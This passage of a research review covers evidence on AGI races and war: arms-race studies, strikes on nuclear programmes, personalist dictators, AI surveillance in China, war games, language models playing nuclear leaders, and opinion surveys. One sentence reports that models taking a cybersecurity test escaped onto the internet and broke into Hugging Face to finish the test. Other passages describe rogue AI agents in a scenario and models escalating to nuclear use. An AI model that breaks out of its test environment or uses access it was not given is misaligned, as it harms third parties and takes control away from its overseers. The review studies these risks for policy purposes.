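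In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) therefore asked researchers to test whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. The answer matters for AGI policy because an agreement to slow AI development would help if the race itself creates fear, but might leave most of the danger in place if hostility between the United States and China would cause both the race and the war.

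In later work, Sample found the link among major powers before the Second World War but not after it. The United States and the Soviet Union had the largest arms race in history and never fought each other directly. Nuclear deterrence is the obvious explanation, but major powers have fought one another so rarely since 1945 that a weak link is hard to distinguish from none. If deterrence is the reason, it lasts only as long as both sides can retaliate. A race for technology that might remove that ability could turn out more like the races before 1945.

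These studies also measure military budgets. Private companies pay for most AI development, so two countries could be racing to AGI without it showing in the figures that Wallace and his successors used. A leader might also fear a sudden technical breakthrough, which is different from several years of steady growth in a rival's spending.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Countries have sometimes attacked a rival's weapons programme instead of trying to build more weapons than the rival. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a country struck, or seriously considered striking, nuclear facilities in a state without nuclear weapons. They found that states were more likely to attack or seriously consider it if they had fought the target before, if the target had a highly autocratic government, or if the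 two countries' foreign policies were far apart. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

Fuhrmann and Kreps' estimate for earlier violent conflict is 2.845, nearly three times its standard error (a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance), so it's unlikely to be due to chance alone. Other researchers reran their code on the same data in 2020 and got the same figure. That confirms the arithmetic, but the data set contains few actual attacks. To get enough cases, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted attacks together with plans that were never carried out, such as the American plans to attack China in 1963 and 1964.

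Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Many of these attacks came during wars that had started for other reasons. The Allies hit a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, for example, and Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr in the 1980s. A country already at war has much less to lose by attacking, so these cases are a poor guide to whether a country at peace would start a war.

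The best-known recent attacks had very different results.

| Attack | Main nuclear targets | How the victim could hit back | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, June 1981 | Unfinished Osirak reactor near Baghdad | Weakly, because it was already fighting Iran | Reactor destroyed, followed by a larger secret programme |
| Israel on Syria, September 2007 | Suspected reactor at al-Kibar | With missiles, which it didn't use | Reactor destroyed, with no known attempt to rebuild |
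| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Three enrichment plants and other sites | With missiles, which it fired at Israel and an American base in Qatar | Plants destroyed or badly damaged, inspectors shut out |
| United States and Israel on Iran, from February 2026 | More nuclear sites, as part of a wider war | By disrupting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, among other ways | Talks to end the war continuing in November, uranium unaccounted for |

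The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the raid on Osirak, once the standard example of a successful preventive strike, turned Iraq's drifting programme into a determined one. Iraq switched to enriching uranium in secret, and inspectors found out how much it had done only after it lost the 1991 Gulf War. Syria's programme depended on a single reactor and North Korean help, so it was much easier to end with one raid.

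Iran had a more advanced programme than either. Murphy (2026), in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, reports that before the June 2025 strikes the country had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% purity, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Israel and the United States justified the strikes by arguing that Iran was getting too close to a bomb, although the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had no credible evidence of a coordinated weapons programme. A government would probably have to justify attacking a rival's AI in the same way, by arguing that the rival could turn it into a weapon.

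The strikes wrecked the machinery, but outsiders now know much less about what is left. Before the bombing, the IAEA had access to all of Iran's declared sites. It had planned to inspect a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the attack began. In November 2026 it still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It also cannot establish the size, composition or location of the uranium stockpile, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

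A second round of attacks hasn't solved this. The war that began on 28 February 2026 brought more strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that Iran might still have the material for up to ten bombs. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) had described a draft agreement in June, but by November Iran was refusing to send its uranium abroad, according to International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026). Later that month, the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still demanding that Iran let inspectors back in, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as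 Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

An attack on a rival's AI programme could end the same way. Large data centres are about as hard to hide as enrichment plants, but a copy of a model's weights is much easier to hide than 440 kg of uranium. The attacker might destroy the computers it knew about and then not know whether its rival had resumed the work elsewhere.

None of the clear cases of a large strike involves the programme of a country that already had nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps deliberately excluded such countries, so their finding that retaliation doesn't deter attackers isn't evidence about nuclear retaliation. Even for targets without nuclear weapons, the finding may understate deterrence, because a government that badly feared retaliation might never have seriously considered an attack.

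Outside their data, the nearest exceptions are small. Iraq fired a few inaccurate missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, and the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear sites in 1969 but didn't attack them. Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers at their bases in June 2025, which shows that nuclear weapons don't protect everything their owner values, but Ukraine was already fighting for its survival. The record therefore contains no example of a country at peace attacking a nuclear power to stop a programme it feared, which is what an American or Chinese strike on the other's AI programme would involve. Deterrence may explain this, or perhaps no nuclear power has yet built anything its rivals feared enough to attack.

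### Leaders whom nobody can restrain

A decision to attack also depends on who makes it. Jessica Weeks's *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) examined which governments started international conflicts, including threats and shows of force, between 1946 and 1999. She separated dictatorships in which powerful insiders could punish the leader from personalist ones, in which they couldn't. She based this on country experts' answers to questions such as whether the leader personally controlled the security services. She also separated regimes whose insiders were mainly civilians from those run by military officers.

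Civilian dictatorships with strong insiders started no more conflicts than democracies did. Military juntas and personalist dictatorships, whether led by civilians or officers, started more. Weeks thinks officers are more inclined than civilians to see force as a solution. In personalist regimes, nobody can reliably restrain or remove a belligerent leader, and the people who rise to lead them tend to be unusually willing to use force. Williams, who uses Weeks's data in the textbook chapter *Checks and Balances*, thinks the main lesson is that some autocracies constrain their leaders as well as democracies do.

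The main weakness is that countries don't get their form of government at random. A state with hostile neighbours may be more likely both to fight and to end up under a general or a strongman. Most of the conflicts in the data were minor compared with an attack on a nuclear power. The data also stop in 1999, when China's leaders still shared power within the Communist Party. Xi Jinping has since removed most of the senior generals who might have restrained him, so the finding about civilian regimes with strong insiders may no longer offer much reassurance about China.

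Only part of Weeks's explanation applies to AGI. If AI let a president do without generals and officials, nobody would be left to punish a reckless decision, and she associates that lack of accountability with more conflict. But the tendency of violent people to win violent contests for power, as Saddam Hussein did, might not apply to a president who won an election and only later escaped all restraint, at least until others began competing for the position.

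Personal rule also seems to make a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons. *Making It Personal*, a 2014 article by Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks, used data on countries since the Second World War and found that personalist dictatorships were substantially more likely than other regimes to pursue them. Earlier researchers had found no consistent link between type of government and the pursuit of nuclear weapons, but they had mostly compared democracies with autocracies, without separating out personalist dictatorships. Such rulers have good reason to fear that foreigners will overthrow them, and few insiders dare to object to the cost of a weapons programme. Among countries that could build a bomb but haven't, those under personal rule have also started more conflicts than the rest.

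Fewer than two dozen countries have ever tried to get nuclear weapons, so a handful of dictators, such as Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, have a large influence on this result. AGI might appeal to such rulers even more than nuclear weapons, because it could protect them from their own people as well as from foreigners. But Iraq and Libya both failed to build a bomb, and Braut-Hegghammer attributes much of that failure to their leaders' poor management. A personalist ruler today would also lack the chips and researchers for AGI, and might have to steal a model's weights or take over a company that had them.

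### What happens when a dictator dies

Some of the worry about permanent dictatorship rests on the idea that death currently limits tyranny. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz tested a similar idea in *When Dictators Die*, looking at 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014. The regime survived the leader's death in 92% of cases, including North Korea after Kim Jong Il died in 2011 and Venezuela after Hugo Chávez died in 2013.

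This figure probably overstates how durable dictatorships are. A dictator has to be fairly secure to die in office, and the weakest regimes fall to coups or revolts long before that. A regime that survives the succession may also collapse some years later.

Still, if most regimes already survive the death of a leader, AI that helped them through it wouldn't change much. Dictatorships more often end because insiders turn on the leader or the public revolts, so AI that prevented coups and protests would do far more to keep them in power.

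A leader's death does change what a regime does, even when the same party stays in charge. Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after succeeding him, and within a few years of Mao's death China was dismantling his economic system. An AI system that enforced a dead leader's wishes, as in the lock-in scenarios, would prevent such changes. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz measured whether regimes survived, not whether they kept the same policies, so their 92% figure is of little use for estimating how much the world would lose if successors could no longer change policy.

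### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most direct evidence that AI can help an autocracy comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. It identified contracts in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies, and compared purchases and unrest across China's prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces.

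Prefectures bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that officials were mostly reacting to it rather than preparing for it.

It's harder to find out whether the technology worked. Places with more unrest buy more of it, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition seem to cause protests. Beraja and his co-authors avoided this problem by using the weather. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether people in a prefecture join in. If facial recognition suppresses protest, favourable weather should produce less additional unrest in prefectures that have already bought a lot of the technology.

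In a prefecture where the police had bought an average amount of AI, a one standard deviation improvement in conditions for protest raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where they had bought one standard deviation more, unrest rose by about 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where they had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other agencies outside the security services, so the result is less likely to simply reflect richer or better-run local governments.

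Companies that received a first security contract after unrest also benefited. Two years later, they had each produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%, and many of these were for commercial customers. They were also about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, so repression need not make an autocracy fall behind in AI.

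Police purchases of facial recognition, unlike the weather, aren't close to random, and the forces that bought it may also have changed their tactics in ways the data don't capture. Censors may have kept some unrest out of the news, although the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of events. The estimate for AI without cameras is also fairly imprecise. Beraja and his co-authors explicitly don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

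Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, point out that recorded dissent in China has kept rising as surveillance has grown. In 2022, after the period that *AI-tocracy* covers, protests against Covid lockdowns spread across the country and some demonstrators openly criticised the national leadership. Both papers' findings can be true, because facial recognition may have prevented some protests while unpaid wages and seized land caused others. Nobody knows how many protests there would have been without facial recognition.

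### Exports, and the limits of prediction

Other governments can buy the same tools. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China exported the most (250 deals), followed by the United States (215). Established democracies bought more surveillance AI on average than other countries. But autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy it from China, and more so in years of domestic unrest. Established democracies showed no such pattern, and the other countries didn't import more of other advanced Chinese technology in years of unrest.

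These purchases also coincided with a decline in democratic institutions. The technology may not have caused the decline, because a government already dismantling checks on its power might buy surveillance systems as part of that effort. The data come largely from company announcements, so they miss secret sales and don't show how buyers used the equipment.

The market has kept growing. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a March 2026 study that found 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance. Carrozza and colleagues think such purchases may matter more than anything AI has done for China's own government, because China built its system over decades on a huge network of local officials and informants, while a would-be autocrat elsewhere can now buy much of the equipment as a package. Their view fits the worry about elected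 leaders who dismantle democracy from within, but so far it is a judgement rather than a measured effect.

Repression can also spoil the data that AI learns from. Eddie Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* argues that people who fear punishment hide their opinions, which leaves AI with less information. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces his summary of an experiment with Chinese censorship data. AI censored less accurately when there had been more past censorship, and its accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people began to say what they thought. Adding more of the same data didn't easily fix this, but data from freer countries helped. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cautions that political talk on foreign platforms often differs from the way people in China express themselves.

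Even with an accurate system, rulers must choose between missing some organisers and wrongly flagging many other people. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) calls this a calibration dilemma. Suppose a city of 10 million people contains 1,000 who would organise a protest. A sensitive system might catch 900 of them but wrongly flag 1% of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. If the police act on every warning, they will anger many people who had no plans to protest. A stricter system might wrongly flag only about 10,000 people but miss half of the organisers.

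More capable AI would probably ease both problems. It could learn from the whole world's writing, and it could investigate each of the 100,000 suspects individually, which no police force has the staff to do. It still couldn't read the mind of someone who had told nobody what they planned. These studies examine systems that recognise faces or classify text, and the limits of those systems are a weak basis for predicting what a ruler with AGI could do.

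Rulers who use facial recognition also still depend on people to make arrests. Truex, in *Will AI create permanent dictatorships*, quotes a warning that AI could remove that limit. *AI-tocracy* reports that police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers the following year, and that a larger share of the new recruits did desk work instead of patrolling. This is only limited evidence, because no government has yet had a police force without people, so there is no data on one.

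## War games, simulated crises and surveys

Nobody can collect data on a world with AGI, so researchers invent crises set in one and study the responses. They have asked officials to play a president's advisers, had AI models play opposing heads of state, and polled thousands of members of the public.

### What an invented crisis can show

Armed forces use some war games for training and others to answer questions. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that the second kind produces evidence about human judgement. No two countries have fought a nuclear war, so strategists have long used games to explore how one might go. They learn most from the players' reasoning, such as which intelligence reports a player ignored, or whether arguing with teammates made someone more aggressive. Organisers therefore question the players afterwards.

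A game can't show how likely war is, because it starts with the crisis already under way. Suppose that 4 out of 10 groups of players attack when they learn that a rival is about to finish AGI. The risk of war also depends on how likely a real government is to face the same situation and believe that its rival is that close. If that chance were 50%, the risk would be 20%, but if it were 2%, the risk would be under 1%. Real leaders might also attack less often than players, who have nothing to lose.

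Surveys reach many more people, so their results depend less on who happened to take part. But respondents usually answer alone, after a few seconds' thought, and no opponent reacts to their choices.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

Girven, who works on RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, reports that the team ran 52 of them in about a year, using nine scenarios, including Cyber Surprise. He says the goal is preparedness rather than prediction.

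Each exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen people play senior members of the National Security Council. They hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss options their staff have drawn up, and recommend what the president should do. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again.

The scenario closest to a race is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). Players first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it considered to be AGI, and asked the government for direct support.

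Players often suggested investing in AI companies, relaxing energy regulations and giving developers access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed more about China. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those who worried most about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

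Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage took more seriously the options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. They also wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Some government procedures only cause delay, but others give people a chance to object, so this is some evidence that a race could help a leader escape restraint at home.

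The evidence is limited, though. RAND didn't assign these beliefs at random, and people who already favour a tough policy on China may be quicker to believe in a first-mover advantage. "More aggressive" also needn't mean an attack. China's decision to race was part of the scenario, and nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise couldn't show whether China would race or how it would respond.

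Players also asked for a government team that could quickly judge whether a company or a rival really had AGI and whether the advantage would last. That seems sensible, since their other recommendations depended heavily on those judgments.

### The same attack with three possible culprits

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario shows how much a government's response can depend on whom it blames. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the scenario. A huge cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players don't know who is responsible until a week later, when they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

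Before they learned this, players considered three main suspects.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Work with China quickly to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess about who was behind the attacks could be disastrous. Fear of more attacks also pushed players towards aggressive and preventive action. Players in all four runs suggested investing in ways to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly. They also looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening cyber defences and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

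Of the 50 players in the four groups, 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of officials, while another had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. Because such different groups all struggled to determine who was responsible, the finding probably doesn't depend on who the players were. It might depend on the scenario, which deliberately withheld the answer.

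A much smaller incident of this kind has since occurred. According to *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that models taking a cybersecurity test had found a way onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, to complete the test. OpenAI could explain what had happened, but a government that suspected a foreign attack would find that much harder.

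RAND has also used this format for dangers other than a race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. In the exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played members of their cabinets. Such exercises can prepare officials for an AI emergency but provide little evidence about whether governments would fight over AGI.

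### Games with an opponent

Players in the older game Intelligence Rising face rivals who can respond. They typically form four teams, which represent technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, and found that governments losing the race sometimes used military action to stop the winners. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers say concern about such military action has grown over time. Companies in the game also tended to stress safety to governments but often neglected it in private.

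"Sometimes" is hard to interpret because the game makes military action more likely in at least two ways. It is about radically transformative AI, so players have less reason to doubt that such AI is coming. In the RAND study of preventive attacks, that doubt was one of the factors that might restrain real leaders. The moderator also influences the outcome by deciding how the world reacts to each move. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 players, including academics and former government officials. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The moderator's judgement was plausible, but it wasn't based on anything the Chinese team had done.

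The games are better evidence of how players get into a crisis than of how likely an invasion is. An hour into the Paris game, two nuclear powers were close to a showdown, although the American team had only tried to slow down a competitor. Real officials considering an export ban could still learn from that.

In July 2026 CSIS simulated a crisis over Taiwan, set in 2027, in which members of Congress from both parties played the US government and an AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and the AI software that schedules cargo. A side won a target by having at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

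The American players spread their defences widely. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupted them for three to five days, and later attacked the software that routes supplies. CSIS concluded that a trained agent can imitate Beijing effectively and urged Congress to pay for more such games. But the agent chose its targets after the Americans had placed their defences, so any competent attacker could have found a gap. One game can't show that Chinese leaders would act as the agent did, especially in a situation unlike the past operations the agent learned from. Such a game may still help defenders find weak points they had overlooked.

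### AI models as heads of state

Other researchers have replaced all the human players with language models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

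In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent couldn't tell this had happened.

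Payne reports how often each model reached four levels of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic attack or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played only 14 times, counting its game against itself as two, so 7% is a single case. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the program's accidents made its choices more extreme. Payne's scale ranks threatening a strategic attack above using tactical weapons, so a model could cross the tactical threshold just by making a threat. Even so, the models were far more willing to use nuclear weapons than any government has been since 1945.

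No model chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, from a minor concession to surrender, even when it was losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves, and after 18% of those at or above the tactical level.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior a great deal. Without one, it was restrained and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it always crossed the tactical threshold and won 75% of the time. Its opponents had come to predict restraint, so they did not anticipate its late escalation. Payne concludes that a model can look safe in one setting and be dangerous in another. But the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so he can't attribute the whole change to time pressure.

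Some of the models' behaviour came directly from their instructions. In one scenario, Payne told the model playing the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this when explaining why it had to act at once. Payne counts such reasoning as support for a theory of how rising and declining powers behave, but a model repeating its instructions is only weak evidence for it. He also told the models that one of the leaders was unpredictable, which probably explains some of Gemini's talk about using its reputation for unpredictability.

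Panda and Reddie suggest that training data explains more of it. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on published text would therefore learn from many more examples of threats than of doubts. Panda and Reddie admit that this explanation is uncertain.

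They mainly object to treating such games as evidence about people. A game between models provides data on models, and human leaders will probably still make the decisions in any real nuclear crisis. Payne doesn't claim otherwise and thinks such simulations are useful for studying people only if researchers check them against known patterns of human reasoning.

### How much the question changes a model's answer

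Payne's results fit earlier work. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had off-the-shelf language models run invented countries, and most of the models escalated. Some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear war. The escalation was often sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, published a policy brief on the research.

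A larger test produced much milder results. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied which country the model was advising. They gave each version to eight American and Chinese models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models could recommend no escalation, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, in up to 22% of answers.

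Models used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games but in under 2% of these answers, partly because the studies count different things. Jensen and colleagues count single decisions, while Payne counts whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of such games. That is still far below Payne's 64% to 86%, so the format probably matters too. Payne's models could lose, and their opponents kept attacking them. The models that Jensen and colleagues tested answered one question, and nothing happened afterwards.

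The answers also depended on which country the models were advising. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy. For example, a quarter of the answers to a sample of questions about China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues also added sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. These increased the rate by up to eight percentage points for some models but barely affected others. They also cite Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

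The models often gave different answers to the same escalation question. All five answers matched only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who asked such a system once could get advice that would have been different a minute later. A promise to leave the final decision to a human wouldn't prevent this.

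The options offered also affect how models answer. In a small sample of questions, Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the options. The models did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions, which the original choice between cooperating and refusing had ruled out. The cooperation rates from the main test may therefore be misleading.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released more capable models than those in either study, and these could behave differently. The finding that results are sensitive to small changes is more useful than any particular percentage, because a government would have to test its own system with its own instructions.

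### Would people authorise a strike?

A researcher studying AI arms races has asked people almost directly whether they would attack a rival to stop its AI. The 42 participants were members of an online group, and many were probably well informed about AI. About half read a scenario in which they were the US president. In the scenario, China's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, and within days or weeks China will give it control of systems including its armed forces. China is hiding what it is doing, and more reliable intelligence will not arrive in time. The president's advisers unanimously recommend an immediate strike "using all available capabilities".

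Of the 21 people who read the scenario, 38% (about 8) authorised the strike. With so few people, the share among similar people could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, and it might be quite different among the general public.

The scenario's wording pushes people towards attacking. The advisers all agree, there is no time to learn more, and the only choice is whether to strike. Kennedy found a slower option in the Cuban missile crisis, but this scenario doesn't offer one, and it doesn't mention that China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. It's somewhat reassuring that most people still refused, but it would take only one president who said yes for a country to attack.

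All 42 people also estimated the chances of cooperation between the United States and China over the next hundred years. Those who had read about the crisis were more optimistic, putting the chance of a joint pause in AI development at 19%, compared with 13% in the other group, and the chance of mutual inspections at 28%, compared with 23%. A difference this large across all the questions would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Perhaps imagining a disaster makes agreement seem more necessary, but the study would need to be repeated with a much larger sample before anyone could rely on the result.

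### How much Americans want to lead

Larger polls have asked Americans about the AI race without mentioning war. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey that asked 3,488 US adults how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a similar survey from spring 2025, in which 2,000 people rated the importance of leading in AI development and use from 0 to 10.

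The result depends on where one draws the line between people who care and people who don't.

| Survey | Answers counted | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2026 | "Extremely" or "very" important | 43% |
| Pew, 2026 | At least "somewhat" important | 77% |
| RAND, 2025 | 10 out of 10 | 37% |
| RAND, 2025 | At least 8 | 56% |
| RAND, 2025 | At least 6 | 72% |

RAND emphasised the 72% and concluded that Americans see AI as a contest the country must win, while Pew emphasised the 43%. Most of the gap comes from counting different answers, so the two figures don't show a sharp fall in support over a year. A person who rates something 6 out of 10 may think it's worthwhile but not crucial. Both surveys are consistent with most Americans wanting the country to lead and a large minority caring about it intensely.

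Neither survey included a question about what people would sacrifice to stay ahead, and someone can want their country to lead in AI without accepting a risk of war. Support also varied a lot by party and age in Pew's survey. Leading in AI was extremely or very important to 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, and to 56% of people aged 65 or over and 26% of those under 30.

In Pew's survey, 36% of Americans said that China was more advanced in AI, and only 12% said that the United States was. Another 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. Many analysts of preventive war assume instead that the United States is ahead and China might attack. A president might find it easier to justify emergency measures to a public that already believes China is ahead. Kennedy appealed to a similar belief about the Soviet Union when he campaigned on the missile gap.

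RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about the US leading in AI but weren't more worried about China leading. This suggests that the worry is mainly about China rather than AI. If so, better information about AI might not reduce it.

### What people think of military AI

A leader who wanted to replace soldiers with machines might also face public opposition. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Finland, Germany, France, Spain and Italy. They asked how appropriate six military uses of AI were, ranging from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

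Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as the machine made more of the decisions. The fully autonomous lethal system was the least popular in all nine countries, including China. People weren't strongly opposed to the other systems. Those who thought AI benefits society were much more likely to approve of military AI, as were those who favoured using military force in general.

People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the reverse. They suggest that some people see military AI as a strategic necessity. This would fit the security dilemma, but the survey shows only that the two attitudes are correlated.

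All six uses in the survey were aimed at foreign enemies or at protecting people in combat. The results therefore don't show whether people would accept robots policing a demonstration in their own capital, which a leader seizing power might need. People in China may also have answered cautiously, since their government punishes some political opinions.

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and more than half thought that authoritarian control of populations deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. This result measures how worried they were rather than how likely they thought such control was, and AI researchers aren't necessarily experts on dictatorship.

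### Comparing players, models and the public

The officials, members of the public and AI models in these studies were answering different questions, so the results don't show that officials are cautious, the public is competitive and AI models are reckless. RAND's players could ask for more information and argue with one another, whereas people in the strike experiment had to choose immediately. Payne's models played over many turns and could lose a war, while poll respondents had nothing at stake.

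A fairer comparison puts people and models in the same scenario, as Lamparth and colleagues did in 2024 with a non-nuclear crisis between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues report that the models in that study could be more aggressive than national security experts, and that their answers shifted when the scenario changed. Payne adds that the models didn't respond realistically to differences between the players they were simulating. These findings support the worry that AI advisers could make a crisis worse, but the models tested are now old, and Jensen and colleagues didn't collect human answers to their own, newer scenarios.

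None of this research has tested the people whose decisions matter most for the risk of war. Presidents and generals in a real crisis may be more careful than players because they and their families could die, or less careful because they could be removed from office or imprisoned if they lose. People who rise to lead personalist regimes seem unusually willing to use force, so American analysts are poor substitutes for them. Group discussion can also restrain an impulsive player, but nobody may be able to restrain a leader who rules alone.

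Researchers could learn more by changing one detail of a crisis at a time, as Jensen and colleagues did by varying the countries. For example, researchers could repeat the strike experiment with several thousand people and tell a random half that China would probably retaliate with nuclear weapons. Another version could add a blockade or an offer of inspections to the list of options. If support for a strike fell sharply in either case, the original 38% would mostly reflect the lack of that warning or those options.

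## Who controls frontier AI in the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments' actions toward the companies that build AI are better evidence of how much control a head of state has over AI today than war games and surveys, which can't show this.

### Who owns the models and the chips

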